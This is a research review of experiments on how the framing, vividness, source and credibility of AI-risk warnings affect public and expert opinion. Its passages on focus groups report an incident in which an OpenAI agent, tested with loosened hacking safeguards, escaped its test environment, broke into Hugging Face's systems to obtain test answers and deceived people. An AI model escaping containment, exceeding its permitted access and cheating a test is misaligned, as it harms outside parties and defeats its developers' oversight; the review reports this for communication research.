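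### Tone or content?

Hou and colleagues' experiment separates wording from content better than Roniger's does, but its wording was not frightening. They mainly tested whether people think differently about AI when a text describes it in human terms. They took published articles about large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and about recommendation systems (which choose what people see on sites such as YouTube), and edited each set into two versions with the same content. In one version, nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

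The wording made almost no difference to the 718 people who read these packets. When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including loss of human control, safety testing and AI's effect on society. The result was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI would match human teachers. The participants were unusually attentive. They spent an average of 38 minutes on the task, and Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. If careful readers do not react to the wording, people skimming the news probably won't either, at least after one text.

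Hou and colleagues included the Doomsday packet mainly to check that a single reading session could change opinions. Some of its readers' opinions did shift, and from this contrast they suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. That is plausible, but their experiment cannot establish it, because the Doomsday packet differed from the others in both subject and tone, and nobody read a calm version of it. Human-like language is also only one feature of style, and a writer can use it without alarming anyone.

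The Doomsday readers became less confident in safety testing, which is a drop in response efficacy. This drop looks more important given Roniger's finding that people who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it. A frightening text that makes testing seem futile may weaken support for laws that require it, but this is a guess, because Hou and colleagues did not ask about such laws.

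A 2025 experiment in *Science Communication* is better evidence of how much a bleak article can change opinions, because it had a control group and about 3,000 participants. The researchers wrote two mock news articles of roughly 400 words, one about the benefits of AI and one about its risks. Both covered the same topics, such as jobs, health care, public safety and education. All participants read a short definition of AI, and the control group read nothing else.

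On seven-point scales, the article about risks worsened people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points, while the article about benefits improved them by only 0.40. Support for developing AI fell by 0.67 points after the article about risks and rose by 0.24 after the one about benefits. The article about risks also increased the importance people attached to federal regulation, but only by 0.21 points, about a quarter of its effect on their expectations of AI. Its readers agreed more strongly (by 0.31 points) that scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI applications. They also had less trust in science to solve problems (down 0.22 points), which may worry scientists who issue warnings.

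The bleak article was about present and near-term harms, so it does not show how people would react to a frightening article about extinction. An earlier experiment used a single sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity", with or without a picture. Among people who saw such a negative message, 55 per cent supported developing AI, compared with 58 per cent of people who saw no message. Although the claim was far more extreme, it had less effect than the 400-word article about jobs and hospitals. This may be because the article was longer or more detailed, or because extinction is harder to believe. The two experiments also used different samples and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

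The *Science Communication* results may also slightly overstate the effect of reading an article. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The control group ended up with 1,330 people and the article groups with 829 and 877. If impatient people are harder to persuade, removing them only from the article groups would exaggerate the effect.

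The experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* compare headlines about extinction with headlines about present harms. ChatGPT rewrote all of the headlines in the style of the New York Times, so the experiments do not show whether a frightening tone persuades more than a measured one.

### Stories, victims and statistics

Alarmist warnings often describe the fate of particular people, while academic ones give numbers. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment on this difference, led by Tabi Ward, with 1,794 people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The researchers wrote short stories about four risks:

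- bias in facial recognition;
- deepfakes;
- harmful chatbots;
- the use of AI to design chemical weapons.

Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

Concern rose after every story, and it rose more when the story had an individual victim. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.016) but tiny, at 0.06 points. One reader in 17 moving up by a single point would change the average by as much. With a standard error of 0.03, the true difference could be close to zero or as large as 0.12.

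Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to vividness, which accounts for 0.04 of the 0.06 points in their analysis. They also tested whether the individual stories made the risk seem more controllable, but this explained almost none of the difference. The text and statistical results describe the individual stories as more vivid, though a figure caption mistakenly describes them as less vivid. As with Roniger's explanations, the researchers measured vividness after people had read the story, so other differences between the stories could be responsible.

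Ward and colleagues present their result as an example of the identifiable victim effect, which is people's tendency to help one particular person more readily than a large or anonymous group. The evidence for this effect has weakened, which is a further reason for caution. When other researchers repeated a classic experiment about donations for sick children with 1,835 Americans, people offered no more to a child with a name and a photograph than to an unidentified one, and no more to one child than to a group of eight. A reanalysis of older studies put the average effect near zero after allowing for journals' preference for positive results. These studies measured giving, not concern, so Ward and colleagues may have found a real effect, but it is unlikely to be much larger than they estimate.

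Stories about victims are also hard to apply to extinction from AI, because nobody has died from it yet. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they point out that their most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed, was invented. Readers therefore do not seem to need a real victim, and a writer can make a future risk concrete. But a nerve agent kills in a familiar way, which is easier to picture than AI systems taking control of the world.

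A climate study comes closer to the missing experiment, because it presented the same facts in a formal and a personal style. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents two forecasts of life in 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. A control group read the forecasts in a neutral, evidence-based report. A second group read AI-written letters in the voice of someone living in 2050. A third group read AI-written letters in the voice of their own child as an adult, which used the child's name, age and home town.

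The letters did not persuade parents any better than the report. On a seven-point scale of support for a package of climate policies, the difference was −0.01 points for the stranger's letters and −0.05 for the child's, each with a margin of error of about ±0.2. At the end, each parent received a 50-cent bonus and could donate it to a reforestation charity. Parents who had read letters were 3 or 4 percentage points more likely to donate, which could be chance. Letters from a parent's own child had no detectable advantage over letters from a stranger.

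Parents who read the letters did feel about 0.6 points more empathy for people in 2050, and more empathetic parents tended to support the policies. But readers of the letters also thought the good future was less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that the two reactions may have offset each other, though this is only a hypothesis because they had not planned the analysis in advance. As with the Doomsday readers, who had less faith in safety testing, people who read a more emotional text came away less hopeful that things could go well.

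Two features of the experiment limit its relevance to alarmist warnings. The letters did not make parents more afraid of climate change than the report did, so the result concerns personal storytelling, not fear. Powdthavee and colleagues also analysed only the 1,654 parents who had opened both forecasts, out of 2,422 who passed their checks. These included 659 readers of the report but 515 and 480 readers of the letters, which suggests that more parents gave up on the letters. Those who kept reading may have differed from the rest.

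Stories can work better when people help to write them. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built an AI system that writes a story with each participant about the participant's own life under a different policy. Compared with reading a ready-made vignette, using the system made the risk feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations in experiments on science funding and satellite cybersecurity. The effect on policy attitudes was 0.54 standard deviations for satellite cybersecurity but only 0.16 for science funding, where the system did not clearly beat a control group that wrote about something unrelated.

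The contrast with the climate letters may arise because most people have already made up their minds about climate change, whereas few have an opinion about satellites. It may also arise because people think harder when they write about their own lives than when they read a letter. If familiarity is the reason, stories about AI may have had more effect when the subject was new than they do now. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the system made risks feel closer even to people who disliked AI, but a campaign could not easily get millions of people to write with it.

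### When a frightening claim is believable

Focus groups in July and August 2026 suggest that writers don't always have to choose between frightening people and being believed, although Roniger's results could suggest that they do. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to scripts about AI risk. In the first round, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from the heads of AI companies, and many participants dismissed the claims as conjecture or fearmongering.

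For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment, hacked others and deceived people. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and most participants had not heard of it. The new script was probably more frightening than the earlier warnings. Many participants were horrified, but they also found the future dangers more plausible than the first groups had.

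This is weak evidence, since Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as by adding an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. Still, the difference suggests that an alarming claim loses credibility when it rests on speculation, and that a real event can restore some of it. Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so people may support regulating AI even if a warning fails to frighten them.

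## What makes a warning about AI credible?

Writers who use an academic framing count on readers to trust the experts cited, follow the argument and accept the evidence. Alarmist writers also need readers to believe them. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, the frightening article probably lost some of its effect because readers found it less credible than the hopeful one.

The few studies of credibility and AI suggest that who gives a warning matters less than campaigners tend to assume, and that a real event may matter a good deal. Most of the studies are small, though, and several have no comparison group.

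### News stories and the outlets that carry them

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes one of the earliest measurements, which Alexia Georgiadis made in December 2022 and published in 2023. Georgiadis ran ten online surveys, each of 50 people living in the United States or the Netherlands. Each group read one article or watched one video about the danger from AI. These included a CNN clip on Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video of Elon Musk, and articles from Vox, Salon and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

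Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next century, before and after seeing an item. Their average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. They also listed three events that could cause extinction. After seeing the item, an average of 40 per cent of participants added AI to their list or moved it higher, and this share ranged from 26 to 64 per cent depending on the item.

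Like the survey at the Harvard talk, these surveys had no control group, so some of the change may have nothing to do with the items. Georgiadis also arrived at the 40 per cent figure by counting people who moved AI up without subtracting those who moved it down. In a later poll, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 500 Americans estimated, before and after reading a short argument, the probability that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. Twenty per cent raised their estimate and 15 per cent lowered it, and the average rose by just 1.3 points. Counting only the people who raised their estimate would overstate the arguments' effect.

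Georgiadis also found that videos raised the estimate by 4.8 points more than articles did, a statistically significant difference. But the videos and articles had different speakers, arguments and lengths, so the format may not be the reason. Readers of the summary disagreed about why the Hawking clip did so well. One credited Hawking's reputation as a genius, while another thought the writer James Barrat, who also appears in it, was a very good speaker. The result for this one clip can't separate the two men's effects.

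Participants said they trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels and would prefer scholarly articles for learning more, but the videos persuaded them most. What people say they trust is therefore a poor guide to what will change their minds, perhaps because few would ever read a scholarly article.

Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* tested the role of trust more directly in April 2023. Seven groups of 50 Americans each saw one news item and said whether they trusted the outlet. More than 80 per cent had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, but only 55 to 62 per cent trusted Fox News.

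| Item | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (percentage points) | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist | 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | 4 | 0.9 |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | 4 | 1.3 |

Concern rose more after items from the trusted outlets than after those from Fox News, but estimates of the likelihood of extinction did not follow this pattern. One of the two *Time* articles raised the estimates most and the other raised them least. The one that raised them most was by Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares and is one of the bleakest writers on the subject. His article did not raise concern more than the other *Time* article did.

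Fox News may also have done badly because the participants came from the online panel Prolific. One reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's earlier study noted that 74 per cent of the panel's members had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. An audience of Republicans might have trusted Fox News more and CNN less. The results are therefore better evidence that people respond to outlets they trust than that any particular outlet is a good place for a warning.

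### Does the messenger matter?

Psychologists have studied how the source of a message affects its persuasiveness since the 1950s. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (1951) gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. They told some students that an article about whether atomic submarines were feasible came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and told others that it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Immediately afterwards, students had moved towards an article's view much more often when they trusted its source.

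Oppenheimer and Pravda differ far more than the sources writers about AI usually choose between. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested a more realistic choice with 2,142 Americans. They randomly assigned people to read that AI was good or bad for the environment, and attributed the text to either a scientist or a news outlet. A control group read neither text.

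In an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the bad news lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100 when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from news media. The good news raised it by about 20 points from either source. The messenger detectably affected only one of the many outcomes they measured, whether people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. They cite an earlier experiment on home heating in which the content of the message mattered but the messenger did not.

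Two things limit how far this result applies to warnings about extinction. In both versions the claims rested on scientists' findings, so the news outlet gained some credibility from the scientists. People can also measure electricity use, whereas nobody can check a forecast of extinction, and readers who can't judge a claim for themselves may rely more on who is making it.

Warnings from scientists who work on AI may carry less authority than warnings from other scientists. ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts* reports a survey in which Americans trusted climate scientists more than AI scientists. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and grouped them by how far they regard science as a source of knowledge and guidance. Among those with the highest regard for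 science, 48 per cent thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 53 per cent of those with the lowest. Quoting scientists may appeal to the first group, but that group was no more worried about AI to begin with.

An argument can persuade people a little without its author's name attached. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers to take part in an experiment, which he reported in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Slate Star Codex, 2016). He used the last digit of their birth date to assign them either one of four essays on AI risk or an unrelated essay on whether we live in a simulation. He removed the authors' names, and 67 per cent of readers had no idea who had written the essay they read.

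Concern rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale. The four essays did better than the unrelated one, but the differences among the four were small enough to be due to chance. The most academic of them, by Lyle Cantor, did about as well as the others immediately after reading, though Cantor estimated that it was a fifth as long.

Some readers still disliked it. One called it "long, wordy, and dry". Another complained that it relied on the names of important people, and that an outsider can't tell whether a writer has picked the few experts who agree. A third thought it read like a good popular science magazine and might reassure people that the ideas were respectable. These were readers of a blog that often discussed AI risk, and only about 2 per cent had never heard of the debate, so people new to the subject might have needed the reassurance more.

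### What to say when experts disagree

One way to use authority is to tell people how many experts agree. Climate campaigners do this when they say that 97 per cent of climate scientists accept that humans are causing climate change. Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments on such messages, mostly about climate change and genetically modified food. A single message raised people's estimate of how far scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, but it raised their own belief in the scientific facts by only 0.12.

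Messages that cite expert agreement are harder to write about extinction from AI, because researchers don't agree on how likely it is. AI Impacts tested eleven texts, including one argument from expert opinion. That argument ranked last at raising readers' estimates of the risk, below a deliberately irrelevant text about AI helping to produce music. Each text had only about 45 readers, so the ranking could be due to chance, but AI Impacts notes that people constantly use this argument in public.

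A reader of the post offered a good explanation. The text said that experts gave "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to extinction, but participants had already put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 24 per cent on average, with a median of 11 per cent. Someone who thinks the risk is 20 per cent and then learns that the experts say 5 would sensibly lower their estimate, even though the writer meant to raise it. The same number might alarm someone who had never thought about the question and assumed the risk was zero.

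Researchers agree more about whether the danger deserves attention than about how likely it is. In Field's survey of AI experts, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 per cent thought that people generally overstate those risks. About a tenth of the experts Field emailed responded, so the true figures could be quite different. Still, a writer who wants to cite agreement can more safely make a claim about concern than one about probability. The Center for AI Safety's statement takes this approach and gives no probability.

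Writers can state uncertainty without losing much trust, depending on how they do it. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, in which they reported facts such as unemployment figures with or without saying how uncertain the facts were. When they gave a numerical range, people trusted the number and its source only slightly less. Trust fell further when they said in words that the figure might be higher or lower. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed 48 studies and found that telling people about a margin of error usually did no harm, whereas telling them that scientists disagreed often did.

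The academic warning invented earlier in this report describes researchers' estimates as ones that "differ widely and rest on limited evidence". That is riskier than reporting that half of the AI researchers who answered the question in a 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent or more, which is equally honest and more definite. The figure would probably not raise the estimate of someone who already thinks the risk is 20 per cent, but a writer who cares about accuracy may have to accept that.

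### Raising objections and answering them

Academic writers also tend to discuss the arguments against their own view. AI Impacts found by accident that this can lower readers' estimates of the risk. In its first small poll, each argument for AI risk came with a list of counterarguments. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it, often while saying that the argument was fairly compelling. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates went up on average.

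Raising objections can help a warning if the writer answers them. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe (1999) combined many experiments and found that messages that raised and refuted objections were more persuasive and more credible than one-sided messages, which ignored them. Messages that raised objections without refuting them were slightly less persuasive than one-sided ones. The list that AI Impacts used left its objections unanswered, and one reader suggested following each counterargument with a response.

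Soares had the chance to respond to objections at the Harvard talk of March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. Kestin asked, for example, whether systems trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier designs would have. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

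Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the two figures are the midpoints of "40–60%" and "60–80%". If a few people near the middle move up one range, the median jumps by 20 points, even if most people don't change their answer. The average, which rose by 6 points, is a better summary.

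People also became surer of their answers. The share who were very or completely confident rose from 17 to 28 per cent, and the share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent. Hearing objections evidently did not stop Soares from persuading part of the audience. The objections may even have helped, but it is impossible to tell without a second audience that heard only the speech.

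The audience was also far from typical. They had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate beforehand was ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Ninety-three per cent already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who come to hear a speaker usually already think the speaker is worth hearing, so the event is weak evidence of how Soares would fare with sceptics. Also, 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left unconvinced.

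### Why AI experts hardly moved

The AI experts in Field's survey, whose views barely changed, were a harder audience because they had not chosen the subject by buying a book or coming to a talk. They also read for less than five minutes and could not question the writer, whereas the Harvard audience had an hour. The difference between the two results may therefore be due as much to format as to expertise, although the ten self-described experts at Harvard did not raise their estimates either.

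Field published four of the experts' answers to a question about what was implausible in the reading, and three of them criticized the evidence. Besides the complaint about dramatic narrative, two participants objected to forecasts that extend a past trend. One wrote that the text "extrapolate[s] naively from a graph" and that trends cannot predict the future. The comments probably concern Aschenbrenner's scenario, which would fit the experts' preference for Russell's more sober summary.

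Field argues that many experts doubt the danger because they don't know the arguments for it. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. Experts who were familiar with such ideas tended to be more concerned. Fifteen per cent of those who knew about "scalable oversight", which means ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, thought that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

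If Field is right, a warning aimed at experts should explain a few concepts carefully before it describes a catastrophe. But the data also fit the reverse explanation, that people who worry about AI go on to read about AI safety. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample from an AI safety fellowship. They were both familiar with the concepts and worried, but the familiarity did not necessarily cause the worry.

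Field also mentions roughly 100 interviews that Vael Gates conducted in 2022, in which machine learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical material. An academic framing for this audience may need to be more technical than most public writing about extinction, which relies on thought experiments about systems that do not exist yet.

### Company leaders and a real incident

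AI company leaders seem well placed to give a credible warning, because they know the technology and have money to lose by criticising it. Social psychologists have long found that people believe a speaker more when the message goes against the speaker's interests. In an experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966), a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power than when he argued for giving them less.

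Engagious tested warnings about AI in two rounds of focus groups, the first on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August. The warnings in the first script came from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found them fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

The focus groups can't show why. Some people suspect that company warnings are a form of marketing, and to them the leaders would not seem to be speaking against their own interests. Conservatives may also think better of AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 56 per cent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 44 per cent of Democrats, in a survey of 5,154 American adults that overlapped with the first round. In late 2024 the figures were roughly reversed.

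For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, and had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. An agent running on the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers.

According to Engagious, changing the script had a "sizable persuasive effect", and the new message worked with men and women of both ideologies. The news had broken about a week before the first round, so it can't easily explain why the later groups reacted differently.

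"Sizable" is the researchers' judgement, because focus groups don't measure effect sizes and Engagious published neither the dial scores nor the number of participants. People in a focus group also hear one another's reactions, which can influence their own.

The rest of the script may have helped too. Engagious had planned to begin with problems that listeners already recognised, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, and to use the credibility this earned when it turned to catastrophe. The script moved from these problems to the Hugging Face incident, then to people using AI to cause catastrophic harm or gain control over others, and then to AI threatening humanity by itself. It ended with six proposed policies, including federal tests for dangerous systems, mandatory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch". The researchers were surprised that raising familiar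 problems did not earn enough credibility on its own, and that listeners also needed a real example of harm.

The acknowledgment in the script that the danger sounds like science fiction may have led participants to name films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. These comparisons seem to have helped people picture the danger without making them dismiss it, although writers on AI risk often avoid them for fear of sounding silly.

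Participants doubted other claims that they could compare with their own experience or that sounded too grand. In the first round, few were persuaded that AI makes people dumber, because those who used it did not think it had affected them that way, though they did worry about children. The claim that AI is "dehumanizing" replaced this one and scored much better. Engagious also played an opposing, optimistic script, and participants did not believe many of its promises of longer lives, abundant food and a booming economy. People who call a forecast of disaster conjecture may well say the same of a forecast of paradise, so the first warning's problem was not only its gloomy tone.

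Participants also doubted the remedies. After hearing about the dangers, conservatives grudgingly accepted government regulation, but they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Some conservative men also worried that American rules would not bind China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. People can therefore believe a warning about the danger and still doubt that the proposed policy would work.

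Anyone who cites the Hugging Face incident in a warning has to describe it accurately, because experts disagree about what it shows. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejects the word "rogue" because the agent was trying to do what OpenAI had asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word is fair if it means only that the agent did something far outside what OpenAI intended. The damage disclosed by 22 July was limited to several credentials and some internal datasets.

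The incident is strong evidence that a developer can fail to contain an AI system, and that a system can harm outsiders while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the agent was trying to get test answers, not control over people. A script that presents it as a small example of failed containment gives critics little to object to. Presenting it as a machine uprising would be more frightening, but a listener who later read Woodward's account would have good reason to distrust the rest of the warning.

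## Do messages about extinction move people less than messages about present harms?

The script that worked best in Engagious's focus groups mentioned human extinction only after lost jobs, harm to children and the Hugging Face hack. Some campaigners think that messages to the public should mostly leave extinction out. Their main evidence is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., November 2025), which reported that Americans found existential risk the least compelling of six themes. The ranking is probably right for the messages tested, but it shows which messages people prefer when they compare several, and a less preferred message can still change minds.

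### Eighteen messages on six themes

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three short messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and respondents picked the most and least compelling.

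Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling. Existential risk scored lowest of all and came last or second to last in most demographic groups.

A theme's average can depend heavily on one message. Mental health scored badly mainly because of the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme averaged zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Existential risk also had only three messages, so better ones might have scored higher. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few of the messages a campaigner could write.

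All four authors work for organisations that try to influence the debate about AI. Trippenbach and Isabella Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which had already published a report on how AI affects things people care about. Jai Bhambra works for the campaign agency Blue State, and Rowan Emslie for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They had a strategy to defend, so a repeat of the test by researchers without one would be useful. But they had no reason to play down extinction, since they take the risk seriously and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

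### How MaxDiff scores a message

The method is called MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling. The 1,063 respondents answered 15,945 questions between them. With four messages in each question, they saw 63,780 messages in total, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,540 times. A simple score for a message is

(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown.

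The score runs from −1, if everyone who sees the message picks it as the worst, to +1, if everyone picks it as the best. The counts below are invented.

| Invented message about | Shown | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 3,540 | 1,240 | 530 | +0.20 |
| Children | 3,540 | 1,130 | 600 | +0.15 |
| Chemical weapons | 3,540 | 890 | 890 | 0.00 |
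| Extinction | 3,540 | 600 | 1,240 | −0.18 |

The extinction message scores (600 − 1,240) / 3,540 = −0.18. The negative score means only that people preferred the other messages, not that this one put them off. Each question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores of all 18 messages average about zero, whether all the messages are excellent or all are useless.

MaxDiff can also make a small difference look large. Suppose 10 per cent of people who read nothing about AI would sign a petition for safety testing, compared with 16 per cent of those who read the jobs message and 15 per cent of those who read the extinction message. The two messages are almost equally persuasive. But if nearly everyone finds the jobs message slightly more compelling, nearly everyone will pick it, and the messages' scores will be far apart.

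Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and relied on people's own judgement of what would move them. Graham and Coppock's work on self-reported attitude change gives good reason to distrust such judgements.

Experiments with control groups show that warnings about catastrophe can persuade people. In Roniger's experiment, the frightening article raised risk perception well above the control group's. It is less clear whether messages about present harms persuade people more. The mock news article about present harms had more effect than the much shorter warning about the end of humanity. But the most compelling story in Ward and colleagues' study was about a nerve agent, not deepfakes, chatbots or facial recognition.

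MaxDiff is more informative about competition for attention. Like a MaxDiff respondent, someone scrolling through a news feed sees several messages at once and chooses between them, and a campaigner writing one headline needs to know which subject people will stop for. Extinction's low ranking is a disadvantage in that competition, even if the people who stop to read about it find it persuasive.

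### Do people avoid thinking about death?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction do badly: people avoid thoughts of death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They concede that applying these ideas to AI is "inferential", because they have no experiments testing this.

The idea about death comes from terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed in the 1980s. They proposed that awareness of death makes people anxious, and that they protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their view of the world. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about another topic, such as watching television. They then judge an essay that praises their country and one that criticises it. Those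 who wrote about death tend to favour the patriotic author more strongly. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" sets off the same defences, so people notice it and then dismiss it.

A 2010 meta-analysis of 277 experiments supported the theory. In *Many Labs 4*, Richard Klein and colleagues had 17 laboratories repeat the essay experiment, one of the theory's classic studies, with 1,550 participants. They found no effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the design. Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski replied that Klein's team had departed from its registered plan by including laboratories with too few participants. When they left those laboratories out, they found the effect in the laboratories that had followed the original researchers' advice.

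If the effect appears only under such particular conditions, it is a poor guide to how people react to a headline about AI. And the experiments measured how fiercely people defended their country after thinking about death, not whether they stopped listening to warnings.

The message test also counts against this explanation. Messages about weapons of mass destruction bring death to mind too, but they did better than messages about inequality, which don't. Children was one of the two strongest themes, and when people in the researchers' focus groups discussed it, they repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots.

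According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 per cent of respondents in 2023 agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and 26 per cent disagreed. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason, given by 36 per cent, was that other problems were more important, especially climate change. This suggests that many of them had considered the warning and decided that other things mattered more. It doesn't rule out a role for fear of death, because people don't always know when they are avoiding a frightening thought.

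### Do people misjudge exponential growth?

People tend to underestimate quantities that keep doubling. Suppose an AI system can do one hour's worth of work, and this amount doubles every six months. After a year it can do four hours' worth. Someone who expects it to gain another three hours each year would predict 16 hours after five years, but ten doublings give 1,024. Psychologists have known about this mistake since the 1970s, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite evidence that even educated people who know about it still make it.

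They argue that this makes scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, seem unrealistic to the public. That is plausible for warnings that depend on speed. But two of the AI experts in Field's survey, who presumably understood exponential growth, complained about forecasts that extend a trend.

But people can understand the warning "AI could cause human extinction" without reasoning about growth. If misjudging growth kept the public from taking the risk seriously, we would expect its estimates to be lower than those of experts. Instead, the Americans in AI Impacts' poll started with a median estimate about twice that of AI researchers, although the comparison is rough because the two surveys worded the question differently. Still, misjudging growth seems more likely to make people think there is plenty of time than to make them think the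 danger is imaginary.

### Does the danger feel too remote?

The last of the three explanations is that people engage more easily with things they can relate to themselves. It is based on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they connect it with their own lives. That finding is about memory, and people can remember a message without being persuaded by it. But the general idea is reasonable, since a parent can imagine losing a child more easily than an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through.

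Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an apparent counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they credit with changing opinion and policy. They argue that nuclear war was not remote for the film's audience, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, writers could make extinction from AI less abstract by connecting it with kinds of destruction that people already recognise.

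Ashkinaze and colleagues tested more directly whether making a risk feel personal changes what people support. Their As-If Machine uses AI to help people write stories, but the risks in the stories were unrelated to AI. Users first described their lives. The system used this to write the opening of a story about them, work out how events would affect them and plan a plot. Users then continued the story for six or seven minutes, and the system suggested the next few words whenever they paused.

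In the first experiment, 333 of 1,007 people used the system to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. In the second, 298 of 894 used it to write about a day when a cyberattack knocked out satellites. The rest either read an expert's story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated.

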